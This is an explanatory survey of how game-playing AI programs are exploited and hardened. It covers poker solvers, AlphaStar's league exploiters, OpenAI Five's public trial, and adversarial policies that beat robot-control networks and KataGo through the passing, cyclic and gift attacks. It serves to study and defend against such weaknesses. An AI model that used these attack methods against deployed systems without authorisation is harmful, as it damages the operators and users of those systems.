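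Libratus started from a precomputed strategy, called the blueprint, and solved the rest of each hand in real time from the third betting round onwards. Earlier programs that did this assumed the opponent would keep playing as the blueprint predicted, so an opponent could exploit them by switching strategy. Libratus instead let an imaginary opponent choose, for every possible private hand, between playing on and taking what that hand was worth under the blueprint, so the new strategy had to hold up against every hand the opponent might have. In one smaller version of poker, this reduced exploitability from 41.3 to 9.84 mbb, while the older method increased it to 397. In another, the older method happened to do better. The 2004 filter of Dalvi and colleagues had a similar weakness to the older method, because it also relied on the opponent behaving as predicted.

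In the first two rounds, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint and rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size in it. This left small gaps that the professionals could look for. Each night, Libratus listed the first-round bet sizes they had used most that day and gave priority to those that were both frequent and far from any size in the blueprint. It then computed responses to them. If a computation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the result to the blueprint.

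Spam filters can also be retrained on observed attacks, but Lowd and Meek's retrained filters learned to rely less on particular words, which a spammer could replace with others. Libratus used the professionals' bets only to choose which bets to compute responses to. It computed those responses from the rules of poker, and they were meant to work against any opponent who made the same bet, not just the four professionals. Brown and Sandholm chose not to train Libratus to exploit the professionals' mistakes, because that would have created new weaknesses.

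An opponent could still waste Libratus's computing time with unusual bets, but teaching it a wrong answer would be much harder than it is for a spammer, who can poison a filter's training mail. Players could also switch to another bet size the next day, though rounding limited their gains and each repair left fewer gaps. Spammers have far more alternatives than these players did. The paper's experiments isolate the benefit of real-time solving but not that of the nightly repairs, so it is unclear how much the repairs contributed to the 147 mbb.

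The margin also does not measure how exploitable Libratus was, since nobody could calculate a best response to it. Match results are still a common measure of poker programs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (March 2026), Provost, Ilenic and colleagues tested language models against a near-equilibrium program. The best model, a version of GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand, while always folding lost 646. They note that such an opponent gains only from moves that equilibrium players never make. It does not gain when a player chooses reasonable moves with the wrong frequency, just as the equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors gains nothing on average against someone who always plays rock. They thought the models were probably highly exploitable because their play was so predictable, but the benchmark cannot measure this.

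### Playing safe and exploiting weak opponents

Equilibrium play gives up winnings against weak opponents, but a best response to an opponent's habits is risky if the habits change or the player has misread them. The restricted Nash response is one compromise. The player builds a model of the opponent, then solves a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise do anything. At p = 0 the result is equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Against one opponent, the strategy for p = 0.5 earned 46% of what a best response would, with 6% of the best response's exploitability.

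Li and Huang (2026) added a safety check in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Their program departs from equilibrium only after it has statistically reliable evidence of a habit. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the exact best response to it and rejects the strategy if its exploitability is over a set budget. They tested this in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, against 24 flawed opponents. The figures are in chips per hand:

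| Strategy | Average gain over equilibrium play | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, opponent fully known | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Compared with the unchecked mixture, the check reduced the gain only slightly and cut the worst-case loss by more than 90%. It also protected against opponents who played badly as bait and then switched to a best response. Such opponents won 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 when they played the same program without a budget.

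The program still earned less than a fifth of what a player with full knowledge of the opponents would have earned, in large part because small habits take a long time to confirm. It can take about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each kind of situation. The program departed from equilibrium within 800 hands against only one of the 12 opponents whose flaws were spread thinly over many decisions, and within 5,000 hands against seven of them.

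*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far a program may depart from a safe strategy over a whole session, so the program can save some of this allowance for better opportunities. In Leduc poker, the program gained 0.0718 against weak opponents and did 0.0126 worse than the safe strategy against the least favourable opponent.

Other recent work tests safety less strictly. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to recognise weak players from earlier hands. It won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from them in Leduc, twice what it won without seeing those hands. In the paper's main test of safety, it roughly broke even against an equilibrium player. But as Provost and colleagues explain, such a player would not punish it for choosing moves with the wrong frequency. The training opponents with hand-written strategies, and nearly all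 of the similar ones used for testing, also never changed how they played, whereas a spammer would.

### Which conditions security problems lack

CFR's guarantee requires a two-player, zero-sum game with known rules. Libratus's safety theorem requires the same conditions and also that players never forget what they have seen. Security problems rarely meet these conditions.

The rules of poker define every legal move, so a best-response calculation can include them all, but nobody can list everything a spammer might do. Image spam, for example, was a move that text filters were not designed to handle. The defender also has to guess the spammer's payoffs.

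In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. With three players this guarantee disappears, because two can cooperate against the third. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) addresses this problem. Spam filtering also involves more than two parties, since a mail service deals with many spammers at once, along with legitimate senders and users whose reports influence the filter. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, note that methods for minimising exploitability typically don't scale to games with many players or very complicated moves.

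Spam isn't zero-sum either. A blocked job offer harms the recipient but earns the spammer nothing, and disguising a message burdens the spammer without benefiting the defender. Treating the spammer as purely hostile can therefore make a filter too cautious, as tests by Brückner and colleagues suggested. But a game that isn't zero-sum can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so their Nash filter needed extra conditions to guarantee a single equilibrium.

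The guarantees for poker programs concern average results over many hands. Such guarantees are useful against bulk spam, where one more message hardly matters, but of little use against phishing, where a single email can give an attacker a company's passwords.

The method of measurement transfers better than the guarantees do. Local best response needs full access to the program under test, and defenders have that access to their own filters. They can build an attacker that uses everything they know about the filter. Whatever it gets through is a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve, provided a real attacker could make the same changes. This bound can be far too low if the test leaves out effective attacks. The poker program built with only a few bet sizes, for example, looked safe as long as its attacker used the same ones.

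## Training against a pool of opponents in StarCraft II and Dota 2

The poker programs computed their strategies by visiting the decision points of the game, or of a simplified version of it. This is infeasible in StarCraft II, a war game in which a player chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and acts thousands of times in a ten-minute match. In 2019, programs from DeepMind and OpenAI reached professional level in games of this kind, DeepMind's in StarCraft II and OpenAI's in Dota 2, a team game. Both laboratories trained neural networks against copies of themselves and had to stop the networks from forgetting how to beat opponents they no longer played.

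### Why self-play goes round in circles

A program that trains only against its latest version can end up back where it started, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. Learning in smaller steps doesn't prevent this. If one player chooses rock slightly too often, the other shifts towards paper, the first then shifts towards scissors, and the two strategies circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. The average of the strategies over time does converge, as in counterfactual regret minimisation. But developers normally keep only the latest version of a neural network they train, as Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP*.

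DeepMind measured the forgetting in small versions of AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared plain self-play with a method that played half its games against earlier versions of the network. The two earned almost the same rating against a set of test opponents, 1519 and 1540. Against whichever earlier version gave them the most trouble, however, their win rates averaged 46% for plain self-play and 71% for the mixture. A network trained by plain self-play therefore usually lost to at least one earlier version more often than it won, a weakness that its rating did not reveal.

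### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

The usual remedy is to keep old strategies in a pool and train against all of them. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum published an exact version for small games, the double oracle algorithm. Each player starts with a few strategies, and the algorithm finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. A procedure called an oracle then finds each player's best response to that equilibrium among all the strategies in the full game, and the algorithm adds these responses to the pool.

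If both players start with only rock, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | a third each | none does better | 0 |

In round 2 the equilibrium doesn't use rock, but rock stays in the pool. When scissors is added, the algorithm can use rock again without rediscovering it. The algorithm stops when neither player can gain from a best response, which means exploitability is zero. In a finite game it always reaches this point, because every earlier round adds a new strategy.

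The choice of opponents also affects how quickly training reaches the equilibrium. Fictitious self-play, an older approach, trains against all past strategies equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if the past strategies are rock and paper, the best response to an equal mixture of the two is paper again, which wins half the games and draws the rest. Scissors would only break even. Fictitious self-play eventually reaches the equilibrium, but more slowly.

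Double oracle saves no work in rock-paper-scissors because it ends up adding every strategy to the pool. It helps in larger games whose equilibrium uses only a small share of the possible strategies. But it requires an exact best response, which nobody can compute in StarCraft.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact steps with learned ones. The strategies in the pool are neural networks, which play one another to fill in a table of average results. The algorithm solves that table for its equilibrium, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new network against opponents drawn in the equilibrium proportions. The new network joins the pool. With 100 networks, the table has 4,950 pairings to estimate.

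This weakens the stopping rule. If training fails to produce a network that beats the mixture, there may be no strategy that does, or training may have missed it.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's version, league training, also uses a growing pool. The main difference, according to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), is that PSRO trains each new network against a mixture of opponents chosen using game theory, while a league keeps training one main agent to beat every opponent in the pool.

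AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to put them above 84% of ranked players. Twelve of them then trained in the league for 44 days, and regularly saved frozen copies of themselves to the pool, almost 900 in all. The twelve had three roles:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained throughout without restarting. They spent 35% of their games on current main agents and 50% on the whole pool of past players. The remaining 15% went to earlier main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
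- Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. When one of them beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, it added a copy of itself to the pool and restarted from its race's original network, which imitated people.
- Six league exploiters trained against the whole pool, looking for strategies that no player in it could beat. They saved copies under similar rules, and restarted a quarter of the time.

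An exploiter can specialise in one trick that the main agents fail to handle, even if it is not a good all-round player. Restarting makes the next exploiter more likely to find a different trick. The main agents keep facing the old trick because the exploiter that used it stays in the pool.

To choose opponents from the pool, the league gave each one a weight that depended on x, the learner's win rate against it. The default weight was (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p puts more emphasis on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. For a pool of four and p = 2, the shares of games would be:

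| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% | 18% |

This matters a lot for defending against rare exploits. If a main agent played 900 opponents equally often and lost every game to one of them, its average win rate would fall by about 0.1%, so training would do little to teach it a defence. Under the default weighting, it would play that opponent repeatedly until it improved.

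Rock Paper Shotgun's *we spoke to google about their ai that can play at starcraft* describes one likely result of this training, in which AlphaStar left a planned gap in a defensive wall of buildings and plugged it with a single unit. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters, which punished imperfect walls.

DeepMind also tested what each role contributed, by training smaller leagues on one map with one race:

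| League | Rating of the main agents | Score of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The pool's score is its expected result against a rival pool when both sides choose their players in equilibrium proportions, so a pool that its rivals can exploit scores lower. Each kind of exploiter helped by about the same amount. By the paper's rating formula, the full league's main agents would beat those trained without exploiters in about three games out of four. However, the opponents used for the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full-scale league, which may have favoured agents that had already trained against similar exploiters.

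Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the pool that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which was the league's purpose.

The main exploiters also became less successful as training went on, and Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to rebuild the league with fewer computers, suggests that exploiters can also fail because they have too little training. Giving them as many training steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days for each restart. With fewer steps, they were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training continued. DeepMind's exploiters also had a limit on their training, so their declining success may have had the same cause.

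### AlphaStar on the public ladder

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, under anonymous accounts. The final version played 30 games with each race and earned ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players.

The anonymity made the ratings fairer but limited what they could show. Opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had no reason to study it and little chance to try the same idea against it twice. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. DeepMind cut short an earlier round of testing after players identified AlphaStar despite the anonymity.

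The paper mentions some of AlphaStar's weaknesses but doesn't list the strategies that beat it on the ladder. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, found that AlphaStar didn't always notice everything when he did several things at once. By then, DeepMind had restricted AlphaStar's view of the map to roughly what a person sees. An earlier version with a fuller view had won all ten games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz. A prototype with the restricted view then lost to Komincz.

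### OpenAI Five's public trial

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five, which played with 17 of the more than 100 heroes, had no exploiters. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. Each time an earlier version lost, it became less likely to be chosen again, so the program kept facing the ones that could still win. OpenAI included earlier versions to prevent what it called strategy collapse, in which the program needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its latest version and forgets the rest.

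On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OG had chosen an unusual line-up to exploit what it saw as the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. OG player N0tail said afterwards that his team would start winning "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games, and he later pointed to flaws in how the program handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map (Irpan, 2019, *openai finals*).

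Matches against professionals couldn't settle the question. OpenAI Five won its last 12 listed games against them, including the two against OG. Even if all 12 had been equally hard, a program that lost one game in five would have had a 7% chance of winning them all. No team played it more than four times in that period, so teams had little chance to test an idea and refine it.

OpenAI (2019) therefore opened the program to the public from 18 to 21 April to find out how exploitable it was. The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier program for one-on-one games.

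OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 99.4% of the games and lost 42, to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those, the win rate is 99.0%.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team beat the bot 10 times and three others each won three in a row. The three-game streaks don't fit OpenAI's totals, since they would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 teams that won at least once. The 10 wins can't be luck, because a team with a 1% chance per game would need about 1,000 games to expect that many, more than it could play in the 78-hour trial.

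It is less clear whether that team had found a weakness or was just very good. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* does not describe the team's tactics, but reports that most of the 115 players who beat the program held Dota's top rank. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, and that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute" exploit that works on hand-written programs. The results support him, since a simple trick would have spread quickly and fewer than 1% of the teams won even once.

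Unlike the matches against champions, the trial showed that some people could beat the program repeatedly, as N0tail had predicted. It also ran for four days without anyone finding a trick that ordinary players could copy, although the average team played only about two games.

A much stronger test followed within two months. OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the original computing. Rerun wasn't designed to exploit OpenAI Five, but it beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, although over 3,000 human teams had rarely beaten it. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96 out of 1.

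### Fresh exploiters against every method

Neither laboratory froze its finished program and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. Experiments first published in 2024 and included in *Reinforcement Learning* did this for five training methods in Street Fighter II, a fighting game for two players. The researchers took the highest-rated network from each method, froze it, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They also tested a network that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent. The two figures in each column are for the left-hand and right-hand player:

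| Training method | Highest rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1682, 1503 | 94%, 94% |
| PSRO | 1262, 1517 | 97%, 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079, 1150 | 100%, 95% |
| Both players learn independently | 1082, 1164 | 96%, 91% |
| The same, with one learning more slowly | 1080, 919 | 96%, 90% |
| Built-in opponent only | not reported | 99%, 99% |

The league and PSRO produced the best players, but the league's network was about as easy to exploit as the networks from independent learning, which were rated several hundred points lower. Poker programs showed the same gap between match results and exploitability. The researchers conclude that training against another learner makes a network somewhat more robust. The averages support this, but the improvement is only a few percentage points, and results varied by up to five points between repeated runs.

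People could exploit the networks too. They beat them fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

These networks were much weaker players than AlphaStar. The game's built-in opponent, rated 1395 and 1541, beat most of them, and all the training ran on a single server with eight graphics processors. A league of AlphaStar's size might do better. But the experiments show that training with exploiters doesn't guarantee protection against a new exploiter afterwards.

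### Steadying self-play

A different line of research tries to stop the circling itself, so that a single network settles near the equilibrium. The basic idea is to pull the strategy towards a reference after each learning step. In Savcı's method for small games, the reference is the running average of the player's own past strategies:

new strategy = (1 − β) · (strategy after the learning step) + β · (running average)

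A strategy that circles the equilibrium has an average near the centre of the circle, so each pull towards that average draws it inwards. The pull is gentle at the default β of 0.02. Pulling towards a fixed reference, such as choosing every move equally often, also stops the circling, but it leaves the strategy slightly off the equilibrium unless the reference is itself the equilibrium.

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, used a periodically replaced copy of its network as a reference during training. Savcı found that this works as well as a running average when tuned properly, but that training can collapse if the reference gets too far out of date. A copy replaced every 200 steps is 100 steps old on average but reaches 200, while a running average with the same mean age stays at about 100. At these settings, training collapsed into an easily exploited strategy in 10 of 40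 runs with the copy and in none of 40 with the running average. Replacing the copy more often removed the difference.

Savcı proves that the method converges when it starts close to the equilibrium, but only conjectures that it converges from any starting point. When β was too large, the strategy sometimes stalled before reaching the equilibrium. The experiments covered small games such as Connect Four and Othello, and the method helped only where plain self-play cycled through the same strategies. It also doesn't help find strategies that the network has never tried, which was the purpose of AlphaStar's exploiters.

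### Exploiters as a standing team of testers

Exploiter agents resemble a security team that a company employs to keep attacking its own product. Lowd and Meek retrained their filter on spam padded with good words, then tested it with the same words. In a league, a new attacker would have searched for good words to use against the retrained filter, and the old lists would have stayed in the training data. The retraining method of Li, Vorobeychik and Chen comes close to this, since it simulates new attacks on each version of the filter and keeps the earlier attacks.

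The comparison also suggests that such a team may miss the same flaws as the developers if it has the same training and tools. Each of AlphaStar's exploiters started from the same network as the main agent for its race, a network trained on human games, and then learned by the same method. Vinyals and colleagues considered it highly improbable that a program that knew only ground units would learn to use aircraft by trial and error, because it would have to build aircraft and use them effectively before gaining any advantage. Every exploiter in the league could miss an exploit that needed a similarly long run of unfamiliar steps.

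Exploiters in a league also have a harder target than real attackers, because the main agent keeps learning while they train, whereas a filter stays the same between updates. The exploiters in the Street Fighter experiments had a frozen target and as much time as they needed. That is closer to the situation of an attacker who has a copy of the product, as Skylight Cyber had of Cylance's.

The standard for success also differs. Training rewards an exploiter for winning as often as possible, which does little to encourage a trick that works once in 50 attempts. Such a trick would be enough for an attacker who sends thousands of phishing messages and needs one password.

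A public trial can cover some of these gaps because it brings in people with different ideas and habits. But the people who played against OpenAI's Dota 2 system had reason to publicize their wins, and the company recorded every game, whereas a spammer who finds a way past a filter benefits from keeping it secret.

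## Adversarial policies against KataGo, and the attempts to defend it

The Street Fighter networks were fairly weak players, so it may not be surprising that opponents trained against them won nearly every game. Go is a harder test, because the best Go programs play far better than any person. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained only to beat one program, called the victim. Researchers tried the idea on simulated robots before KataGo, which was the strongest Go program anyone could download at the time.

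### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked networks that another group had trained by self-play to control robots in two-player contests. In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In another, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, and in a third, two wrestlers each try to stay standing longer than the other.

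Most earlier attacks on game-playing networks changed the victim's input directly, for example by adding noise to an image. Gleave and colleagues ruled this out as unrealistic, since a pedestrian can step in front of a car but can't edit the pixels in its camera. Their attacker controls only the opposing robot. It can play the victim as often as it likes but can't inspect the victim's network. Because the victim doesn't learn during the attack, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and train with ordinary reinforcement learning.

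The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed. As the blocker, the attacker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The goalkeeper also stayed on the ground. In wrestling, falling loses the game at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

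To find out why the adversarial blocker won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games but did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. The adversarial blocker had therefore won through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won under 1% of the running and wrestling games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to win.

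Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to beat a normal blocker, and one retrained against both lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. These attackers had to trip the runner by lying in its path, which is a form of blocking. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that more retraining of the same kind might eventually remove tricks that work purely by confusing the opponent.

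### How KataGo chooses its moves

The simulated robots moved less well than people do, so their vulnerability might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by attacking KataGo, a Go program that David Wu had published in 2019. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that among very strong players the better one wins.

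KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. Without search, KataGo picks its move from those probabilities alone. Normally it also reads ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. Each step of the search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each step is called a visit, and more visits per move make KataGo stronger.

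KataGo plays itself using search, then trains its network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game. A better network improves the search, which produces better training examples. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest version available in 2022, which by their estimate had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on a single V100 graphics processor.

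### Training against a frozen KataGo

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads it can, but could not use the network's weights. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker with KataGo's own method, with two main changes. In the first, which they call victim-play, the attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

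The second change is that the attacker's search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. In self-play, a program can use its own network because it is playing itself. Suppose a trap wins if the opponent makes a certain mistake and loses otherwise, and the attacker's network would make that mistake 1% of the time but KataGo's would make it 90% of the time. An ordinary search would give the trap a 1% chance of working, while a search that uses KataGo's network would give it a 90% chance.

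The faster version of this search models KataGo as playing without reading ahead. An exact version simulates KataGo's whole search at every reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The faster version was good enough for most of the experiments, even against a KataGo that did read ahead.

The attacker's network started from random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against a strong opponent and had little to learn from. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, and switched to a stronger one each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Once the attacker could beat the newest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search.

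Timbers and colleagues had developed much the same method to estimate exploitability. In small games, where they could check it against the exact answer, it found between 86% and nearly 100% of what a true best response would win. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, it found 99% of the possible winnings against a player who moved at random, while local best response, the poker researchers' method, found 65%. Against a player who always called, it found only 69% while local best response found 99%, so the method can miss a lot even against a very simple opponent.

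Wang and colleagues also attacked a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. They reported that the attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. With that much search, the copy probably played at least as well as a top-200 professional. It was unclear whether the method would work against a program well beyond human ability.

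### The passing trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting territory. The rules KataGo trained with skip this step, so an area full of KataGo's stones and a few dead enemy ones does not count as KataGo's territory until KataGo has captured the enemy stones.

The first attacker took one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest. KataGo judged that it had won, so it passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and its corner was worth more than the territory KataGo could count. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

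Most Go players would say that KataGo had won these games. It made a mistake under the rules it was trained on, but the mistake is little evidence of how well it understands Go. A little search largely prevents the mistake against the attacker's lower-compute search, but not against its exact search. With eight visits, KataGo lost 15% of games to the former and 88% to the latter.

Wang and colleagues fixed the problem with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The rule made KataGo only slightly weaker in normal play, where the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits.

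### The cyclic attack

They then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and this exposed a much more serious weakness. Understanding it requires knowing how captures work in Go. Players put stones on the intersections of a grid, and the empty points next to a stone are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

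Most groups are lines or clumps, but a cyclic group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, explains that the attacker first builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way out, but it doesn't take them. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the ring is captured. The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game.

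The attacker's results, using 600 visits per move of its own, were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows show results against KataGo with the passing patch. Without the patch, the attacker won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not caused the weakness. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, but more search clearly does not solve the problem within the computing time most users would accept.

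Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to 10%. The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so it is not just a better player that was trained more efficiently. Czarnecki and colleagues' argument had made this kind of non-transitivity seem unlikely when one of the players is far above human level.

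### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted its new opponents' replies. The attacker loses to amateurs, so its wins against these programs suggest that they share KataGo's blind spot.

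A person was better at adapting the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. On an online Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people later used the same strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

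Pelrine's wins are stronger evidence of a general weakness than the attacker's. The attacker might have found a particular sequence of moves that only one network gets wrong, but a person could use what Pelrine learned against programs whose networks outsiders could not inspect. KataGo had been in wide use among enthusiasts and professionals for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness, though players could carry out the attack by hand once they knew what to look for.

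### KataGo's first repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This mild form of adversarial training was meant to teach KataGo about these positions without weakening its normal play.

By May 2023 the repaired KataGo beat the original attacker in about 94% of games without search, and in all 50 test games with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days against the repaired networks. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

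Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with two later networks, which had had more than twice as much of this training. Several of them had worked on the first attack. The last column gives the attacker's total training, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of KataGo's:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training |
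|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently to set up the recapture of one. But the attacker has arranged the board so that the recapture would break the superko rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network is superhuman from 64 visits upwards, so 512 visits is a serious test. However, the gift attack became much less effective with more search.

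In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. The May network was trained on these positions and still lost to the next attacker, which built larger, longer rings. The May network lost more often at 65,536 visits than the December network had, but this doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo worse, because the two networks faced different attackers, trained in different ways, and each win rate is only a lower bound on exploitability.

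The new attacker started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The earlier attacker accounts for 3,378 of the total 3,671 GPU days, so the new attack took about 290, or 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU days that KataGo had used by then. An attacker who has the previous attack can therefore produce the next one with little extra compute, as long as the defender keeps fixing only the attacks it has seen.

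### Nine rounds of attack and defence

People use KataGo to study Go, so its developers put strength in ordinary games first when defending it. Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence that put robustness first. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, and trained them alternately. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

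After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers with a moderate amount of search. It quickly reached a win rate of over 95% against each new attacker, but rarely 100%, even though the attackers' strategies were poor by normal standards. The last attacker, which trained for longer than the others, still beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

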